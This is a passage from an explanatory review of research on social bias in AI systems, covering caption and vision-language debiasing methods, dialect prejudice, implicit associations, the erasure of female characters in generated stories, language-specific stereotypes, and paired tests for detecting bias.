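To train a rewriter, the researchers took human captions and added both errors. For the first, they hid the gender words and used a classifier to predict the gender from the rest of the sentence. If the prediction was wrong, they swapped the gender words to fit the stereotype. For the second, they used T5 to replace random words and kept the versions that made the gender easier to predict. The rewriter then learned to recover the human caption from the biased one and the photograph. It can correct any captioning model's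 output without access to that model.

Hirota and colleagues applied LIBRA to nine captioning models and 10,780 photographs. Stereotyped wording decreased in all nine models. Gender errors fell in seven, with the largest drop in the oldest model, NIC, from 23.6% to 5.7%. They rose from 3.0% to 4.6% in OSCAR and from 3.5% to 4.1% in GRIT, the two models that initially made the fewest errors.

The increase for OSCAR doesn't necessarily mean more bias. Many of the new errors were in photographs that didn't show the person clearly enough to tell their gender. More than 90% of the skateboarders in the training data were male, so a model that always guesses "man" will usually be right but will mislabel the women. LIBRA labeled one hard-to-see male skateboarder a girl. "Person" would have been a better answer than either guess, and some of SFID's captions use it.

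Correcting only one of the errors can worsen the other, as happened with an older method, Gender Equalizer. It trains the captioning model to base gender on the person in the image. This cut gender errors from 14.6% to 7.8%, but the measure of stereotyped wording rose from 1.4 to 6.8. LIBRA lowered both, to 5.1% and 0.4.

Correcting bias in a caption can lower its score on common quality metrics, because they compare it with human captions, which also contain stereotypes. In the training data, "posing" appears mostly with women. When LIBRA changed "a man standing" to "a man posing" in front of a truck, one such score fell from 79.6 to 47.5, while the CLIP score, which measures how well a caption fits the photograph, rose slightly.

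### Chat models that read images

Users can ask current chatbots to describe a photograph, answer questions about it or judge the person in it. Some of the text methods work poorly for these tasks. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several on ten pairs of occupations, such as lawyer and legal secretary, using pictures in which only the person's gender changed. The table shows how strongly that change affected the models' choices, so lower numbers are better. Self-Debias is the rule from Schick and colleagues.

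| Model | Unmodified | Reprompting | Explanation | Self-Debias | CED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.2 | 24.4 | 13.6 | 23.3 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.7 | 13.8 | 7.4 | 14.8 | 4.1 |
| InternVL2 | 16.2 | 18.9 | 14.2 | 13.6 | 9.1 |

Explanation lowered bias in all three models, but it cut Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 77.7% to 69.9%. Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding (CED), the paper's own method, kept every model's accuracy within three points of the original.

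CED compares a model's response to an image with how it would respond if the person pictured were of a different gender or race, without generating a second image. It shifts the model's internal representation of the image along a gender or race direction learned from about 1,000 photographs per group. At each token, it finds the layer where the original and shifted versions disagree most and mixes their token scores from that layer. It then uses the mixed scores to choose the next token, considering only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability in the original version.

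In one example, the unmodified model chose "legal secretary" with a probability of 93.7% for the original picture and 77.3% for the version with the other gender. With CED, the figures were 75.5% and 82.2%. The gap shrank from 16.4 points to 6.6 but changed direction. The published measure doesn't capture this reversal because it uses absolute differences.

In free descriptions, CED reduced the gender gap in the frequency of stereotyped words by 38% on average. Generating 128 tokens took 7.8 seconds with CED, 5.5 with the unmodified model, 10.2 with reprompting and 12.1 with Self-Debias. Xiao and colleagues used a tenth of the test data to tune the strength of the shift for each model and test. A developer with a new task would therefore need some labelled examples first.

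*GGSS* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) edits the visual tokens that represent an image before the language part of the model reads them. A small share of these tokens, such as those for faces or clothing, carry most of the information about race or gender, while those for the background or a person's pose carry almost none. GGSS learns the directions that represent race and gender from 480 photographs in which only the face's apparent race or gender varies. It then removes these directions from each token, more strongly where they are more pronounced. It does this by rotating the token's vector without changing its length, because plain subtraction sometimes damaged the largest of the four models tested.

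In one test, the models had to identify people in pictures as nurses or doctors. The gap between men and women fell from 0.60 to 0.03 in one version of LLaVA-1.6 and from 0.40 to 0.18 in Qwen3-VL. This result alone doesn't show that the answers improved, because a model that labelled everyone a doctor would also have no gap. But general accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the original for all four models. Adding a fairness instruction to the prompt was unreliable and raised racial bias in one LLaVA model's answers about salary and education by 85%.

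Methods built for CLIP don't transfer easily to these models. Sun and colleagues adapted one such method, BendVLM, in two ways. One adaptation reduced bias less than GGSS did, and the other ruined two of the four models, cutting Pixtral's general accuracy from 53.6% to 6.9%. They suspect the poor results come from the adaptation rather than from BendVLM itself, which edits one embedding per query instead of many visual tokens.

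GGSS and CED both require the model's weights, so customers of closed chatbots can't use them. At the strength that reduces bias most, GGSS also largely removes the model's ability to report the targeted attribute from a close-up of a face. That may be acceptable in a system that shouldn't consider race, but not in one that has to describe a person's appearance on request. At half strength, Qwen3-VL still recognised race almost as well as before (within four percentage points) and kept 55% of the reduction in bias on the salary and education questions.

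## Biases that output checks miss

A model that screens loan applications might return only the word "decline". A filter will find nothing wrong with that word, even if the model would have approved the same application written in another dialect. The bias is in how the decision depends on the applicant, which the decision alone doesn't reveal. Detectors also miss biases that do appear in the output when they have no category for them, or when the bias consists of leaving a group out.

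### Judging people by their dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers' character. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. In one pair, "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". They put each version into prompts such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and measured the probability of various adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race.

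With $a_i$ and $s_i$ for the prompts containing the African American and standard versions of tweet $i$, the association between an adjective $x$ and the dialect is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x \mid a_i)}{P(x \mid s_i)}$$

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.4% after one version and 0.2% after the other, that pair contributes 0.69. An average of zero would mean that dialect makes no difference. The researchers also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects and combined the results.

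The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports tests of 12 models, the newest of which was a 2023 version of GPT-4. When the prompt named African Americans, GPT-4's strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When only the dialect differed, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

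Dialect also affected decisions. In mock trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models preferred conviction 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they preferred a death sentence over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. Real courts don't work this way, so the figures don't predict real verdicts. An output filter would have found nothing to flag, since "convicted" is a normal answer to the question.

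Training on human feedback improved only the explicit associations. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives the models linked to African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For speakers of the dialect, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that chance could easily explain. A developer who tested only for explicit racism would have seen a large improvement and missed the remaining bias against the dialect's speakers.

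Newer models show the same pattern. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and a small GPT-4 model rate the same pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three rated the African American versions as less articulate, by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations. When a model rated both versions in one prompt, the gaps generally grew, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. Employers who ask a model to rank candidates make this kind of comparison. The increase was less consistent in other Llama models. Part of the articulation gap may also come from the translations, which paid workers wrote more carefully than people usually write tweets.

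The newest model in these dialect tests is Claude Haiku 4.5, released in 2025. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) gave it 15 pairs of sentences, each with an African American English version and a standard English version, and had it choose between two jobs for the writer of each version. It chose janitor over software engineer for 14 of the African American English versions and eight of the standard ones. It also called the writer lazy for ten of the African American English versions and three of the standard ones. The sample is tiny, and the pairs don't always match in meaning or tone. For instance, "I am exhausted" is paired with "I be tired as hell".

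A loop of criticism and revision reduced the gap in all three models that Ullasci and colleagues tested. However, bias is harder for a critic to detect when the output is only a job title than when it describes a stranger as "lazy".

### Associations in models that pass explicit tests

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of BBQ's unanswerable questions. They then gave it a task modelled on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with ideas. In their version, the model gets a shuffled list of words and writes one of two labels, such as "girl" or "boy", after each. Implicit bias here means only that stereotypes appear in such indirect tasks.

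Let $A$ and $B$ be the words that the stereotype links to groups $a$ and $b$, and let $N(a,A)$ be the number of words from $A$ that the model labels $a$. The score is

$$\frac{N(a,A)}{N(a,A)+N(a,B)} + \frac{N(b,B)}{N(b,A)+N(b,B)} - 1$$

In one response, GPT-4 labelled five humanities subjects and two sciences "girl", and five sciences and two humanities subjects "boy". This gives a bias score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43, where 0 is balanced and 1 is completely stereotyped. In another response, it labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant ones "black", for a score of 1. Some of that association may come from the figurative use of colours, but a weaker bias remained when names of African origin replaced the colour words.

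Bai and colleagues found bias of this kind in 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models, including Claude 3 Opus. They also tested decisions. In one test, a model wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then decided which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Either choice is reasonable for one couple, but over many prompts the models tended to give men the career workshops. GPT-4 also tended to recommend white candidates for executive jobs and Black candidates for secretarial ones. Decisions were less biased than word pairings. The models refused about 20% of the tests.

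Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on newer models using 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. They compared direct answers with answers given after written reasoning. The OpenAI row compares two different models.

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
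| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut the score by more than two thirds in two rows and hardly changed it in the others. The largest reductions were for well-known stereotypes, such as the links between Black people and guilt and between women and family. Reasoning didn't weaken associations with no social content, such as how the word "cause" tends to appear near unpleasant things. So reasoning seems to help most with stereotypes that a model can easily recognise, and may help less with obscure ones.

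An output check can sometimes catch these associations. In an example from *Could you be wrong* (2025), a follow-up prompt led ChatGPT to identify the bias in its own word pairings. But when someone asks for advice about one couple, the output contains only one pairing, which is too little to judge without the full list that would show the pattern.

### When a group disappears

A story in which a pig walks to the river and "it" admires the water will pass any filter for gender stereotypes. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) examined 23,800 animal stories, which six models wrote by continuing a sentence in which an animal says it must go somewhere. The prompts used seven animals and four destinations. Software identified the pronouns for the animal, and its labels agreed closely with the researchers' own on 200 stories. The last row gives the results of an earlier survey in which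 1,327 people completed nearly the same sentence.

| Writer | Female | Male | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| OLMo3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| Mistral Medium | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| All six models | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| People | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |

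Only 513 stories had a female main character, and more than half of those characters were cats. Of 3,400 stories about bears, eight had a female bear. Changing the sampling temperature made little difference.

Finkley and colleagues say that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female character, but the factor is nearly five if only stories with the river as the destination are compared, since the survey used no other destination. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of characters were female and 65.6% were neutral, while 46.7% of people's characters were neutral. Neutral wording alone can't explain the gap in female characters. If the models had made a random selection of people's characters neutral until 65.6% were neutral, about 9% would still have been female. The models must also have favoured males when they chose a gender, or avoided gender most often where people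 would have chosen a female. Cats provide some evidence for the second explanation. They were the animal that people most often made female, and they were neutral in 88.6% of the models' river stories and 52.7% of people's.

The researchers suspect that developers trained the models to avoid gender as a precaution against bias. Walsh calls this a hypothesis in UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), because most of the models are proprietary and outsiders can't see how companies trained them. English speakers also commonly call an animal "it", so the models may treat human characters differently.

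A correction that rewards neutral wording can make a bias harder to notice. Across all the stories, the gap between male and female characters is 38 percentage points, with about 19 males for every female. If a rewriting system changed enough pronouns to make 90% of the characters neutral but kept that ratio, about 9.5% would be male and 0.5% female. The gap would shrink to nine points, even though females would be just as rare among the gendered characters. A developer should therefore track the share of females among gendered characters as well as the gap.

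### Stereotypes that depend on the language

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, looked for patterns across about 650,000 stories by 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, such as a religion or an income level, and placed them in one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. Combining the 79 possible attribute values with the 36 situations made 2,844 prompts per language, which native speakers translated by hand. Three other language models then read each story and recorded the character's remaining attributes.

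Most of the authors work for Giskard, which LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) describes as a specialist in AI security. Giskard sells AI testing, so it gains if developers decide that existing tests are inadequate. It has published the stories, ratings and code, which lets others check the results.

The main measure compares how often a trait $b$ appears in characters with attribute $a$ and in characters overall:

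$$\text{lift}(a,b) = \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)}$$

Suppose 8% of all characters work in the arts, but 40% of non-binary characters do. The association between being non-binary and working in the arts then has a lift of 5, because 40% is five times 8%. Le Jeune and colleagues kept the 1,580 statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2. Then 247 people in the UK rated whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype. The researchers counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

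Every model produced harmful associations, ranging from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Twelve models linked Jewish characters with finance. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced harmful associations despite scoring 99.7% on BBQ, an explicit test of bias. Most of these biases are distributional, meaning they appear only across many stories, so even a perfect filter that checks one story at a time would miss them.

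About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. For example, its English stories tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated, and it linked rural life to illiteracy almost only in languages associated with developing countries. A few associations, such as the one between poverty and disability, appeared in all ten.

Developers have to count outputs separately for each language, because counting only English outputs will miss the local stereotypes and pooling all the languages can hide them. Suppose an association has a lift of 4 in two languages and 1 in the other eight. If each language contributes the same number of stories and the trait is equally common in all of them, the pooled lift is only 1.6, below the threshold of 2.

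The true number of harmful associations is probably higher than the study's count. About 90% of the raters were white, and people in the UK may not recognise a stereotype familiar in India or Ukraine. The study included no sub-Saharan African or Southeast Asian languages, and people checked the recorded attributes only in English and French. But a count of pairs can't show which attribute is responsible for an association, because a character's attributes can overlap. English stories linked Christians with several negative traits, apparently because many of the Christian characters were working-class Latin American immigrants.

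Instructions in the prompt had a limited effect. Forbidding stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

### Categories missing from the labels

Counting outputs can help balance only labelled attributes, and common image classifiers have no categories for disability or social class. Adding a non-binary label wouldn't help much, because a classifier would have to infer gender from hair or clothing, which relies on stereotypes. Text is easier to check because a character's gender can be explicit. In *StereoTales*, all 23 models linked non-binary characters with the arts and creative industries.

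Social class receives less attention than race or gender, but models' associations with it can be as strong. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applied the word test to medical settings and found an average score of 0.56 for socioeconomic status, compared with 0.61 for race and 0.40 for gender.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't fully solve this. Le Jeune and colleagues had their 23 models rate the associations that the people in the UK had rated. The models' ratings followed the human ones fairly well, but were 0.13 to 0.31 points lower for stereotypes about education, income, age, religion and several other attributes. For gender they were 0.12 points higher. These differences are small on a five-point scale, but if a filter blocks anything rated 4 or above, a stereotype about poor people that humans rate 4.1 could get 3.9 from the judge and pass. Education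 and income were also among the attributes with the most harmful associations.

Counting each attribute separately can also miss bias in how attributes combine. If 100 pictures of chief executives show 50 white men and 50 Black women, they are evenly split by gender and by race but include no Black men or white women. Counting combinations would reveal this, but the number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. The 19 attributes in *StereoTales* form 171 pairs and 969 groups of three, and each attribute has several values. Most of the combinations would be too rare to measure without a very large set of outputs.

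In images, a stereotype can also appear in the clothes or the setting. If a set of 50 male and 50 female doctors shows the men operating and the women comforting children, an attribute classifier will score the set as perfectly balanced. Shukla and colleagues, in their study of side effects between attributes, labeled clothing with a model that answers questions about images, but this works only if someone thinks to ask about clothing. Safety filters don't catch what these checks miss, as the *CuRSE-Bench* tests of culture-specific harms showed.

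### What a paired test can expose

Output checks are still worth running because they catch slurs and open stereotypes with little effort. Developers can also find some of the hidden biases with a paired test, in which they give the model two inputs that differ only in a detail linked to a group, such as a name or writing style, and compare the outputs. Karvonen and Marks did this with matched résumés in their hiring experiments.

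In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) applied the method to complaints in a US government database about financial companies. Two language models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles covering two age groups, two levels of education, three kinds of place and three socioeconomic levels. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and a third system, Jev, then decided whether the customer should get no remedy, a non-monetary remedy or money.

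A simplified version with two styles shows how to read such a test. Suppose a bank runs 1,000 complaints, each in the style of a college graduate and of someone with only a high-school education. In 25 cases only the graduate version gets money, and in 20 cases only the other version does. With $n$ for the number of pairs, and $b$ and $c$ for these two counts, the gap between the groups and the rate of disagreement are

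$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{disagreement} = \frac{b+c}{n}$$

The gap is 0.5 percentage points, and the decisions disagree in 4.5% of cases. Most of these disagreements cancel out, so they show that the model is sensitive to wording rather than biased towards graduates. The margin of error for the gap is roughly $1.96\sqrt{b+c}/n$, or 1.3 points either way, so the bank couldn't tell which group the model favours. It would need about 14,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

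Priest used 1,000 new complaints in 36 styles from each rewriting model, enough to detect small differences. Older, college-educated and higher-status styles got slightly more generous remedies, but no gap in monetary awards exceeded 0.5 points. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3% of the time. For an individual customer, the arbitrary effect of wording was therefore a bigger problem than group bias.

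The test also showed that rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its socioeconomic gap by 87%, while the model stayed about as sensitive to the facts. With Jev, the same rewriting reversed two gaps, so developers can't assume it will work on another system. Rewriting also didn't make individual decisions more consistent.

A paired test can detect bias only in the attributes its designer chose to vary, and only under the conditions of the test. Kondapally and colleagues found larger dialect gaps in direct comparisons than in separate ratings, so a company that ranks applicants against one another should test rankings.

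Running the test on every request would take many more model calls. Even one alternative version needs a rewrite and a second decision, which raises the total from one call to three, and testing all 36 styles would take 72. The result for a single request would also be hard to interpret. In the bank's example, the graduate version does better in 25 of the 45 disagreements, or 56%, so one disagreement is almost no evidence of bias against either group. The rewrite may also have changed the content of the complaint. When two language models audited a sample of Priest's rewrites, one flagged changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of them and the other in 11.7%.

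A lender that makes few but important decisions could still run the model on a second version of each application and send the case to a person when the two results disagree. At the bank's rate, people would review 45 of every 1,000 cases. They would catch some arbitrary decisions, but they would never see the applications that the model wrongly declined in both versions.
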